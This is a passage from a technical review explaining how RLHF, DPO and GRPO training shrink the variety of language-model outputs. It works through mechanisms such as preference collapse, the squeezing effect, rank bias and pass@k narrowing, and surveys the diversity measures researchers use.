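*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which a model virtually disregards minority preferences. The simplest way to cause it is to maximize reward with no penalty. If 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, that answer has the higher average reward, so a model scores best by always giving it.

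A KL penalty prevents that outcome but adds the reference model's bias. Suppose 80% of raters prefer answer a to answer b, but the reference model favors b by 99 to 1. With β = 1, the odds for a are 4/99, so the model gives a only about 4% of the time. With β = 0.1, the odds for a are about 10,600 to 1, and b nearly disappears. A β of about 0.23 would reproduce the 80/20 split, but only for this prompt. Reference odds and rater splits vary across prompts, so no single β can match the raters on all of them.

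To look for lopsided reference models in practice, Xiao and colleagues sampled pairs of answers from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, two older models, and computed how each reference model divided its probability within a pair. The split was often close to 0% and 100%, while the reward models' preferences were much more even. These splits are weaker evidence that the models favor one opinion over another than they appear, because two replies can make the same point and still have very different probabilities. Xiao and colleagues suggest length as a likely cause of the splits, since every extra token multiplies a reply's probability by a number below 1.

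### What matching the raters would take

To reproduce the raters' shares, training would have to reward variety directly. Xiao and colleagues prove that, if the model can represent any distribution and training finds the optimum, the extra term has to be −log p(y), apart from terms that don't affect the result. The objective becomes

Σ_y p(y) [ r(y) − log p(y) ]

The average of −log p(y) is the entropy, which is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly. The distribution p(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r) maximizes the average reward plus the entropy. For two answers, these probabilities are exactly the shares of raters who prefer each answer under the Bradley–Terry model, so an 80/20 split among raters gives an 80/20 split in the replies.

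Slocum and colleagues split the KL penalty into two terms, one that rewards entropy and one that rewards outputs to which the reference model assigns high probability. In ordinary RLHF, both terms have weight β. Matching the raters' preferences requires an entropy weight of 1, which is 10 to 100 times the usual β.

It also requires removing the reference model's influence, which brings back the bad text. When Xiao and colleagues trained OPT-1.3B with the entropy term and no reference model, it stopped producing natural sentences. Its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is, was 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. They suggest this happens because there are so many possible replies. Nearly all strings of tokens are nonsense, and if each gets even a tiny share of the probability, together they outweigh the sensible ones. Both teams therefore propose objectives that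 keep some of the reference model's influence.

Matching is not obviously the right goal either. Suppose 80% of users want answer *a* and 20% want *b*, and the model can't tell which user it is talking to. Always giving *a* satisfies 80% of them. Matching their preferences, by giving *a* 80% of the time and *b* 20% of the time, satisfies 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A developer who wants to satisfy as many users as possible would therefore choose the collapsed model. The reasons to prefer matching are other aims, such as showing people the range of views that exist or offering something new to a user who asks again. Xiao and colleagues limit their goal to prompts that have no single correct answer.

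### Would a different penalty help?

The usual KL penalty, called the reverse KL and often described as "mode-seeking", averages log(p/p_ref) over answers from the model in training. The forward KL, often described as "mass-covering", instead averages log(p_ref/p) over answers from the reference model. It becomes very large if the trained model stops producing something that the reference model still produces, so it seems like the right protection for rare forms.

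GX-Chen and colleagues argue that this intuition doesn't carry over. It comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a complicated one. A simple curve can't cover two peaks properly, so the choice of divergence decides whether it sits on one peak or stretches over both. A language model is flexible enough to cover both peaks under either divergence. What the penalty changes is the target, and the target itself may have only one peak. Adding a forward KL penalty to the reward gives the optimum

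p*(y) = β p_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number larger than any reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. If two answers have the same reward, their denominators are equal and the reference odds survive, just as before.

When rewards are unequal, the change is larger than "designed to mode collapse" might suggest. In the 80/20 example, this formula gives shares of about 96.5% and 3.5% with β = 0.1, and 99.6% and 0.4% with β = 0.01. The minority answer's share is still far below 20%, the proportion of raters who prefer it. But at β = 0.1 it appears about once in 29 replies instead of once in a million, because its share now shrinks roughly in proportion to β rather than exponentially as β falls.

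*The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that researchers have overlooked alternative divergences as a way to prevent the loss of variety in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The 80/20 figures support the claim that the choice of divergence matters. They also support GX-Chen and colleagues' narrower point that a forward KL penalty alone does not produce a target in which all good answers are likely. Xiao and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a broad family of divergences, because each still multiplies the reference model's odds into the result.

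### How equally good answers can still disappear

Training often changes the odds between equally good answers, even though the optimum preserves them. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for each, using a range of β values and random seeds. With an ordinary KL penalty, all but one run ended up producing a single answer, usually 1, which the starting model already favored.

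A lopsided reference model could explain some of these results, because the optimum would preserve the imbalance. It can't explain a run that ends on the answer to which the reference model gave a lower probability. The word "most" suggests that some runs ended this way, so the training process must have affected the outcome as well as the objective.

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on the objective of maximizing average reward. An answer's effect on the average depends on how often the model gives it, so a common answer gets a stronger push than an equally good rare one. For gradual training on average reward alone, they show that the odds between answers i and j change at the rate

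d/dt log(p_i / p_j) = p_i A_i − p_j A_j

where A is an answer's advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward.

In the earlier example, a common correct solution has a probability of 40%, a rare one 10%, and wrong answers 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so both solutions have an advantage of 0.5. But the common one gets a push of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the rare one only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If training follows this equation until wrong answers fall to 1%, the odds between the two solutions go from 4 to 1 to about 30 to 1. The rare solution falls from 10% to about 3%, whereas in the filtered model it would have risen to 20%.

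Sinha and colleagues show the same pattern on a grid with two equally rewarded goals, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. A model trained with GRPO found both goals early on, but by the end nearly all its attempts went to the one with more paths, even though the experiment included an entropy bonus. An answer that a model can reach in many ways may have a similar advantage over one it can reach in only a few.

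Their claim that this collapse is inevitable regardless of KL regularization is too strong, because a KL penalty pulls the odds back towards the reference model's. Later in the same paper, they say that the penalty opposes the collapse and needs careful tuning. The push towards collapse also fades as wrong answers disappear, because the advantages of the correct answers shrink towards zero. Their result is best read as an account of what happens on the way to the optimum. If β is small, the penalty's pull is weak, and training may end long before it has restored the odds. Dymetman notes that some recent work on reasoning models drops the penalty altogether. Without it, a model that always gives one correct answer scores exactly as well as one that gives them all.

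Dymetman adds that training may also fail to reach the filtered model because the network may be unable to represent it. A network can easily memorize one correct answer, but to keep all of them in the right proportions, it must adjust the probabilities at every point where the answers diverge. If it can't represent the ideal mix and β is small, a narrow model that is almost always correct scores better than a varied one that sometimes makes mistakes.

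Dymetman tested this on strings of three symbols from a three-symbol alphabet. A string is correct if its first and last symbols match, as they do in 9 of the 27 possible strings. The model could see only the previous symbol when choosing the next one, so it could not check the match directly. At β = 0.2 it put 97% of its probability on the three strings that repeat a single symbol, and at β = 0.1 it put 97% on just one of them. The other six correct strings, which make up about 49% of the filtered model, nearly disappeared because they were hard for this model to produce reliably, not because they were rare. Dymetman also saw collapse at small β in a model that could represent the right mix, so limited ability is only part of the explanation.

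### Every answer keeps some probability

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every output a nonzero probability, the KL-regularized optimum does too, and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof is correct, because the optimum multiplies each reference probability by an exponential, which is never zero.

But the guarantee is too weak to be of much use. In the 80/20 example with β = 0.1, someone who asked the same question a hundred times would have about a 0.01% chance of seeing the minority answer. With β = 0.01, the odds against seeing it on any one try are more than 10^60 to 1. Any model that ends in a softmax gives every token some probability, so even text-davinci-002, with its near-identical paragraphs about bugs, would count as not having collapsed. A probability above zero does at least mean that a different prompt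 or further training might make the answer likely again.

### Do raters prefer familiar text?

Answers can lose out because raters like them less, because the reference model already neglected them, or because training happens to pass over them. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) proposes that preference itself also counts against rare forms, because of what it calls typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have met before and to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better. If raters do the same, they will choose the more conventional of two equally good answers.

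Zhang and colleagues model this by splitting the reward in two:

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)

Here r_true is the answer's real quality. A base model gives conventional text a higher probability, so log p_ref serves as a measure of how typical the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. (They also include a noise term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives

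p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y) × exp( [r_true(y) + α log p_ref(y)] / β )

Since exp((α/β) log p_ref) is the same as p_ref raised to the power α/β, this becomes

p*(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp( r_true(y) / β )

The last factor is the same for answers of equal quality, so their new probabilities are the reference model's probabilities raised to a power above 1 and rescaled. If α equals β, the power is 2. Three equally good answers with shares of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 then have squares of 0.49, 0.0625 and 0.0025, and dividing by their sum gives new shares of about 0.883, 0.113 and 0.005.

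| Answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.70 | 0.883 |
| Less common | 0.25 | 0.113 |
| Rare | 0.05 | 0.005 |

The common answer gains about a quarter, and the rare one loses more than 90% of its share. This is the same as halving the temperature for whole answers, except that the change is in the model's weights, not in a setting the user can adjust. Training also reinforces common answers more strongly, which works against rare ones. But typicality bias lowers the share of rare answers in the optimum itself, so even perfect training would not restore it.

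The formula assumes that the reference model is also the model used to measure typicality. In practice, the reference model has usually undergone SFT, so the probabilities it assigns to answers may differ from the base model's and from how likely raters think those answers are.

### Measuring the bias

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They selected 6,874 pairs in which both answers responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token under two large base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5, then used a Bradley–Terry regression to test whether the answer with the higher average tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

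The estimates of α were positive, at 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of about 0.07. This means that an answer one standard deviation more typical than the other in its pair had odds of about 1.4 to 1 of being rated more helpful. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

These numbers can't be substituted directly into the exponent 1 + α/β, because the regression used the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, the α in the formula would be a hundredth of the estimate, so with β = 0.1 the exponent would be about 1.06 instead of 6.7.

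The odds are safer to use because they need no conversion. At β = 0.1, the optimum raises the raters' odds to the 10th power, and 1.42 to the 10th power is about 33. If two equally correct answers are one standard deviation apart in typicality, the ratio of the more typical answer's probability to the other's would be about 33 times what it was in the reference model. That is a large effect from a mild preference, if the raters were really responding to typicality.

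### Could the bias be a difference in quality?

The answers in each pair were matched only on correctness, so one could still be clearer, better organized or more relevant to the question. Base models also give low probability to clumsy grammar and sudden changes of subject, which raters have good reason to mark down. Some of the measured bias may therefore be a preference for better writing.

A rough calculation suggests that unmeasured differences in quality could explain much of the estimated bias. Odds of 1.42 are equivalent to winning 59% of comparisons, a modest advantage. Suppose an answer one standard deviation clearer than its rival has twice the odds of being rated more helpful. If clarity and typicality had a correlation of 0.25, clarity would account for about half of the bias. With a correlation of 0.5, it would account for nearly all of it. Both correlations are plausible. Length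 could also contribute, since the later words of a long answer are often easier to predict, and raters may prefer longer answers because they are more complete.

The regression could instead underestimate the bias towards familiar text, if original answers are often better and raters reward them for it. HelpSteer's correctness ratings can't show whether this happens, and neither can the adjusted estimate from the full dataset, which also accounts only for correctness.

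Zhang and colleagues also tested four other preference datasets, using 2,500 pairs from each and five base models. The preferred answer was the more typical one in about 54% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This shows the pattern is common, but it is weaker evidence of bias than the HelpSteer result because these pairs were not matched on quality at all. One of the datasets, UltraFeedback, uses GPT-4's judgements instead of people's, and another mixes sources.

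The HelpSteer result shows that raters score typical answers higher when the answers are equally correct, but not that they prefer them because they are typical. A more direct test would give raters the same content in a common and an uncommon wording that other people had already judged equally clear.

The effect on a rare form, though, ultimately depends on what the reward model learns from those ratings. A clear but unusual answer loses nothing if the model learns to recognize clear writing. But if the model learns that typical text usually wins, it will score unusual answers lower even when they are just as clear, and RLHF will amplify the difference. This could happen even if the raters had no bias towards familiar text.

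## How do individual preference and reinforcement updates pass over rare outputs?

Because training usually stops well short of the KL-regularized optimum, a model's final probabilities also depend on the path of the updates. These updates can disadvantage rare outputs even when raters or a checker score them no lower than common ones. Penalizing one unlikely answer can lower the probability of other unlikely answers, and reinforcement learning can only reward answers that the model produces.

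### The two pressures in DPO

For each prompt, DPO uses a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Its loss is

L = −log σ( β log[ p(y⁺) / p_ref(y⁺) ] − β log[ p(y⁻) / p_ref(y⁻) ] )

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The quantity inside σ is the margin. It measures how much more the model favors the chosen answer over the rejected one than the reference model does. The loss depends only on the margin, so it can fall even if both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further.

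One update changes the model's weights in proportion to

β (1 − a) × [ ∇ log p(y⁺) − ∇ log p(y⁻) ]

where a is σ of the margin and ∇ is the direction that raises a quantity fastest. The first term is the same upward push that SFT gives to an example answer. The second is that push in reverse, applied to the rejected answer.

The factor 1 − a makes updates smaller as training separates the two answers. It starts at 0.5, when the model and the reference model are identical. With β = 0.1, it drops to a fifth of that value once the odds of the chosen answer over the rejected one have grown about 3.5-billion-fold. Over 100 tokens, that takes a shift of only about 25% per token. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* that this still doesn't shrink updates enough for rejected answers that are already fairly unlikely.

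### The squeezing effect

The shop's chatbot again opens with "Hello" 70% of the time, "Hi" 20%, "Hey" 8% and "Howdy" 2%. Suppose an update only penalizes "Howdy". The logit changes are those of an SFT step on "Howdy" with the signs reversed. With a step size of 1, the logit of "Howdy" falls by 0.98, and the other three rise by 0.70, 0.20 and 0.08. The last column of the table shows the result of penalizing "Hello" instead.

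| Greeting | Before | After penalizing "Howdy" | After penalizing "Hello" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hello | 0.700 | 0.806 | 0.596 |
| Hi | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.281 |
| Hey | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.100 |
| Howdy | 0.020 | 0.004 | 0.023 |

Penalizing "Howdy" lowers the probability of "Hey" by over a third, although no rater objected to "Hey". The probability of "Howdy" itself falls by less than 0.02, while that of "Hello" rises by more than 0.10, with most of the gain coming from "Hi" and "Hey". Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect.

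The squeezing effect happens because the update multiplies each unpenalized greeting's probability p by exp(p), and the softmax then divides every result by the same total, here about 1.75. "Hello" gains because its multiplier, exp(0.70) or 2.01, is larger than that total. "Hi" and "Hey" lose because their multipliers are only 1.22 and 1.08. A fifth greeting with a probability close to zero would lose about 43%. Among the unpenalized greetings, the rarer ones therefore lose a larger fraction of their probability. An SFT step on "Hello" has the opposite pattern, and the rarest greeting loses the smallest fraction.

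*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) explains why the most likely output gains probability when training makes a target output less likely. Apart from lowering the target's own logit, the most efficient way to reduce its probability is to enlarge the softmax denominator, and raising the highest logit enlarges it most. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reproduces the effect in a bare softmax classifier, so it does not require a language model.

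In the last column of the table, penalizing the likeliest greeting makes all the others more likely, including "Howdy". The squeezing comes from penalizing answers that were already improbable.

In DPO, the upward push on the chosen answer offsets part of this effect. At the first token where the two answers differ, the upward and downward pushes act in the same context, so their side effects on other tokens' logits cancel. After that point the preceding text differs, so each later token of the rejected answer is penalized in a context that the chosen answer never reaches.

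### Where the probability went

Ren and Sutherland tested this on the same small Pythia and Qwen models they had used to study SFT. The DPO pairs came from existing datasets, so other models or people had written both answers, and the model being trained was unlikely to produce either.

Nearly every tracked answer became less likely during DPO, including the chosen ones. Rewordings of the chosen answers fell in probability faster than the chosen answers themselves, because the training did not directly push the rewordings up, but more slowly than rewordings of the rejected answers. The margin between chosen and rejected answers kept growing throughout, so the training was still improving on the DPO objective.

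To find the missing probability, Ren and Sutherland looked at the model's top choice at each position, given the preceding words of the chosen answer. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 in eight epochs. For a 100-token answer, that would raise the typical top token's probability from about 32% to 53%. The rise was faster than the one SFT had produced for its own training answers, from −130 to −90. The top tokens do not necessarily make a good answer. Ren and Sutherland suggest that strengthening them reinforces the model's existing biases and may explain why some models repeat phrases after preference training.

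The result closely fits the squeezing effect, but it has the same limitation as the SFT test, because the tracked answers were not chosen for being rare.

One repair is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before running DPO as usual. The extra SFT makes the rejected answers likely, so DPO then penalizes likely answers instead of improbable ones. With this change, other answers lost probability more slowly during DPO, and the top tokens gained it more slowly. ChatGPT and Claude 3 compared the resulting replies with those of a model trained in the standard way. Before DPO, the repaired model won 47% of comparisons with either judge, as one would expect after training on worse answers. Its win rate was 65% with ChatGPT as judge and 52% with Claude after two epochs of DPO, 69% and 60% after four, and 67% and 54% after six. These win rates measure the quality of replies, so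 the evidence that the repair protects variety is the slower loss of probability among the tracked answers.

### When the chosen answer also loses

Preference training can lower the probability of the chosen answer, an effect called likelihood displacement. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced it with a single prompt that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They used DPO to train the models to prefer one single-word answer to another. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

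The greeting example can't produce this result, because if an update raises the logit of "No", lowers that of "Never" and leaves the rest alone, "No" must become more likely. In a real network, the logits are linked because the model computes each one by multiplying the same hidden state, its internal summary of the text so far, by a vector for that token. DPO shifts the hidden state along the vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never". Whatever the two vectors have in common cancels out, and a shift in the remaining direction may raise the logit of "Yes" more than that of "No". Displacement therefore differs from squeezing in that the answer that gains probability need not have been the most likely one before the update.

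Preference training can make the chosen answer less likely, especially when the model represents the chosen and rejected answers similarly. Razin and colleagues used the model's hidden states to score how similar the two answers were in each pair of a public preference dataset, then trained on groups of 512 pairs with different levels of similarity. The chosen answers lost more probability in the groups with higher scores and gained probability in the groups with low scores. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the losses.

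They then used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. In more than 70% of the preference pairs, both answers were refusals, so training raised the probability of one refusal while lowering that of a similar one. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the least similar answers prevented the drop.

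These models usually refused, so the experiment doesn't concern a rare form. But it suggests that a rare form could become less likely even when raters prefer a reply that uses it. If raters prefer a friendly "Howdy" reply to a curt "Howdy" reply, training on that pair could make both less likely and "Hello" more likely. Displacement is not always harmful. Razin and colleagues note that DPO generally improves instruction following, and often the probability may move to an equally good wording.

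Sampling both answers from the model being trained reduces squeezing, because the rejected answer is then usually one the model was fairly likely to give. It does not prevent displacement when the two samples are nearly the same. The refusal experiment, for example, used pairs sampled from the models themselves. This method also creates a problem for rare forms, because they seldom appear in a model's samples.

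### An answer that never comes up earns no reward

Reinforcement learning depends entirely on the answers sampled during training. Suppose a model gives a certain correct solution 1% of the time, and GRPO draws 16 answers to the problem. The chance that the solution appears at least once is 1 − 0.99^16, or about 15%. The other 85% of groups provide no direct evidence that the solution works. Raising the chance of sampling it to 95% would take about 300 answers.

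When a group of sampled answers doesn't include the 1% solution, the effect on that solution depends on the other answers. If it is the only correct solution, every answer in the group scores zero, so GRPO makes no update apart from the KL penalty and the solution's probability stays at 1%. When the solution does appear, usually once, GRPO reinforces it strongly. GRPO divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's scores, so one correct answer among 16 has an advantage of about 3.9, compared with −0.26 for each wrong one.

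The rare solution is more likely to disappear when the model also has a common correct solution to the same problem. Most groups then reinforce only the common one, which lowers the rare one's probability each time. If that probability falls to 0.5%, the rare solution has only about an 8% chance of appearing in the next group of 16.

Chance and small differences in reward can also compound. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a blog post by Alex Turner and Michael Einhorn, gives an example where the completion "wedding" earns a reward of 1 and "party" earns 0.5. Each time the model outputs "party", its estimate of the average reward drops. The next "wedding" then exceeds that estimate and is reinforced again, and this can continue without limit. A commenter blamed the example's learning rate, which lets a single outcome replace the whole estimate. Turner stood by the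 analysis but said later evidence had made him think RLHF was less responsible for mode collapse in language models than he had believed.

Penalties for wrong answers work differently in reinforcement learning than in DPO. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that when training lowers a wrong token's probability, each alternative's logit rises in proportion to the product of its own probability and the wrong token's. The most likely alternative therefore still gains most. But an unlikely mistake has little effect on average because the model rarely samples it, whereas a DPO dataset can penalize an answer that the model would almost never give. And if the mistake is the model's most likely answer, penalizing it can help every alternative, as penalizing "Hello" did. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier experiments consistent with this, in which training that only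 penalized wrong answers improved success at every number of attempts, while training that only rewarded correct ones reduced diversity. The rewards may therefore narrow the model's outputs more than the penalties do.

### Rare proofs that earned a reward and still lost

GRPO also tends to neglect rare answers that do get sampled, so sampling can't be the whole explanation. In *Rewarding the Unlikely*, He, Fried and Welleck (2025) studied formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. They trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that could already prove some theorems, with GRPO for one pass over about 9,600 theorems, sampling 32 proofs for each. On 200 other theorems, the trained model did much better than the original when both had up to 16 attempts, but worse when both had several hundred (the maximum was 512).

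Andre He and colleagues ranked the 32 proofs for each of the first 800 training problems by their probability under the original model, then checked which correct proofs had become more likely by the end of training. The higher a correct proof had ranked, the more often its probability had risen. The lowest-ranked correct proofs almost never became more likely. The researchers call this pattern rank bias.

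The least likely proofs matter most when a user can make many attempts. If a model solves a theorem once in 512 attempts on average, raising that rate by 20% barely changes the chance of success in a single attempt, but it raises the chance of at least one success in 512 attempts from 63% to 70%. The same increase for a theorem that the model already proves half the time adds almost nothing at 512 attempts, because success was already practically certain.

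He and colleagues attribute the bias against rare proofs to the optimizer, meaning the way gradient steps change the network, rather than to the GRPO loss. The loss depends on the ratio between an answer's new and old probability, up to a cap, so doubling a tiny probability improves the loss as much as doubling a large one and takes much less probability from other answers. If anything, this should favor rare proofs. Consistent with their explanation, the same bias appeared in a toy problem with a small network and 128 possible actions. Taking more gradient steps on each batch also helped the rare proofs, probably because the common ones reached the cap first and stopped contributing to the updates.

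This diagnosis was reached by elimination, and the experiments don't show which property of the optimizer causes the bias. One possible cause is spillover. In Ren and Sutherland's analysis, an update on one answer also raises the probability of others that the network treats as similar. Common proofs probably resemble one another and gain from each other's updates, while an unusual proof gains only from its own. Updates on later theorems could also push the model back towards its usual style.

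The ranking also treats each distinct text as a separate proof, so some "rare" proofs may be common arguments with unusual variable names. GRPO did not only narrow the model, which solved 7,860 of the 9,600 problems during training, while the original model solved 7,707 with the same number of attempts. A reward that favored less likely correct proofs reversed the bias, which at least shows that GRPO can reinforce such proofs.

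### Rare steps in a line of reasoning

A long solution can be rare because of a single unusual step. *Distributional Biases in Post-Training* (Bu, Huang et al., 2025, later accepted at an ICML 2026 workshop) represents reasoning as a path through a branching diagram, where a step is easy if the base model takes it with high probability and hard if the model rarely takes it. The paper proves that, in this setting, several common algorithms without a KL penalty eventually drive the probability of every valid path with a hard step towards zero. The trained model then fails on problems that can only be solved by such a path.

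The proof depends on how often each step leads to a correct answer across many problems. An easy step works on more problems, so it gets a larger advantage. It also starts with a higher probability, and each update widens the gap between its probability and that of harder steps. The result was tested in a simulation with four layers of two states each.

| Training | Valid, easy steps only | Valid, with a hard step | Invalid | Hard paths among valid ones |
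|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 21.7% | 8.1% | 70.3% | 27% |
| REINFORCE | 94.3% | 3.4% | 2.2% | 4% |
| PPO | 91.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% | 6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 46.5% | 16.3% | 37.3% | 26% |

If training had only removed invalid paths, the hard paths' share of the output would have risen from 8.1% to 27%. Instead, REINFORCE cut it to less than half of the original 8.1%. The KL penalty kept the balance between easy and hard paths almost unchanged, but more than a third of the output from the model trained with it was still invalid.

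Part of this result arises because Bu and colleagues assume that the less likely a valid path is, the fewer problems it solves. That assumption is reasonable for a trick that works only on unusual problems, but not for an uncommon method that works as well as the standard one. They also caution that their model leaves out too much to apply directly to large language models.

### Does this training narrow the set of solvable problems?

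The usual measure is pass@k, which Chen and colleagues used for SFT. It is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. It can miss some losses of variety, since a model that no longer produced nine of its ten correct methods for a problem could keep the same score.

As with repeated passes of SFT, pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on one problem from 50% to 90% and lowers it on another from 1% to 0.1%. Average pass@1 rises from about 26% to 45%, while average pass@256 falls from about 96% to 61%.

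Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, coding and questions about images. Models trained with verifiable rewards scored higher than their base models at small k, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. In a separate run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 steadily fell. The trained models left more problems entirely unsolved than the base models did, and the base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved.

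Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems that the models had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems and 23 of the trained model's 25. Guessing is even less plausible in coding, where a program has to pass every test. Raising the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the base model's narrowed the gap between the two models only slightly. Drawing 32 samples per problem in training instead of 8 also helped slightly. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising, although a penalty that weak does little to keep the trained model close to the base model.

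They concluded that the methods of the time made existing solutions more likely without creating new ones. *ProRL*, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, disputes this. According to *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), *ProRL* argues that prolonged reinforcement learning expands the range of problems a model can solve and keeps the trained model ahead of the base model.

More recent work suggests that training produces both gains and losses. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. A fall in the total number solved therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new. When training used only problems that the model had initially failed in all 8 attempts, pass@256 on difficult benchmarks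 rose above the base model's. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) traces the decline in solvable problems to those that the base model solved only occasionally. Its proposed training method helped mostly by keeping those problems solvable.

How much a model newly learns from reinforcement learning seems to depend on how long it trains. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems for which a small model's most likely answer was correct only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 samples, so training had mainly made existing solutions more likely. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning itself, though better formatting accounted for a larger gain.

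But longer training can also reduce accuracy. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models with five common recipes, and in each case accuracy improved for a while and then dropped abruptly. They group answers into strategies, which are sets of answers whose probabilities updates tend to raise or lower together, and link the drop to training that concentrates on one strategy per problem. Two of the recipes included a fixed penalty for moving away from the reference model, one of them a KL penalty, and neither prevented the drop. This is consistent with the KL-regularized optimum, where a large enough gap in reward outweighs any fixed β.

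## At which training stage does variety fall, and how much of the fall is the removal of wrong answers?

Every stage of post-training can reduce variety, and researchers can't tell from theory alone where most of the loss happens. They need to sample from the same model before and after each stage, and to measure how much of the lost variety was good answers rather than wrong ones.

### How researchers measure variety

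Most studies draw several answers to each prompt and score how much they differ. The simplest score counts the distinct token sequences in the set, usually one to five tokens long, and corrects for length. Any change of wording raises it. "Hello, how can I help?" and "Hi there, what do you need?" share no words, so they count as very different even though both greet the user and offer help.

Embedding diversity comes closer to measuring differences in meaning. A separate network turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The score is the average distance between the embeddings of pairs of answers. It is 0 when all the answers are the same and near 1 when they are unrelated.

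The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of different answers. For K answers, it takes the K-by-K table of similarities, divides every entry by K, finds the eigenvalues λ_i of the result and computes

exp( −Σ_i λ_i log λ_i )

Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated answers score 16. Two answers with a similarity of 0.9 score about 1.2.

Another score measures how much the answers contradict one another, using a classifier that estimates whether one answer implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, 1 means they are logically neutral, and above 1 means contradictions outweigh implications.

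Embedding scores track human labels fairly well. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, cite a benchmark on which an embedding score distinguished more varied sets of human-written answers from less varied ones with about 90% accuracy. But they argue that embeddings can miss patterns unlike those in the embedding network's training data. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* (2026) gives examples from fiction, where stories converged on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even after training designed to preserve diversity. Researchers usually use word-sequence and embedding scores to check whether such training has preserved diversity.

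Like the collision ratio, these scores measure how spread out the answers are, not whether any particular form is present. Even before training, most sets of 16 answers don't include a form that has a 1% share. Drawing more answers per prompt would help only a little. Suppose a model's common answers are 0.1 apart on average, and a rare form is 0.5 away from all of them. With a 1% share, the rare form raises the average distance from 0.100 to 0.108, so the score would fall by only about 7% if training eliminated it. Counting the form directly would work better, because a form that makes up 1% of answers to every prompt should appear about 80 times across 500 prompts with 16 answers each.

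### Early comparisons of SFT and RLHF

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT with RLHF on summaries of Reddit posts. They fine-tuned a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters on human-written summaries, then trained it further with RLHF at β = 0.05. For each of 500 posts, they drew 16 summaries from each model at temperature 1.

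The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much less varied in both word sequences and meaning. The contradiction score did not differ meaningfully. Kirk and colleagues also compared one summary from each post with those of other posts, to see whether the model wrote in the same way whatever the subject. RLHF lowered variety here too, but by much less. Models of several sizes from another family, OPT, showed the same trends.

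They also tested whether the reward model's scoring alone could explain the similarity of summaries across posts. They had the SFT model write 16 summaries of each post and kept the one the reward model scored highest, without training on the scores. These summaries were at least as varied across posts as ordinary SFT summaries, in both word sequences and meaning. The reward model's scoring therefore can't fully explain the narrowing across posts, and the training process must have contributed.

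RLHF also produced better summaries, as judged by GPT-4. Raising the KL penalty lowered quality, as expected, but it also lowered the variety of summaries for each post. At the optimum, a stronger penalty should bring the model closer to the more varied SFT model, so this result is another sign that trained models can end up far from the optimum.

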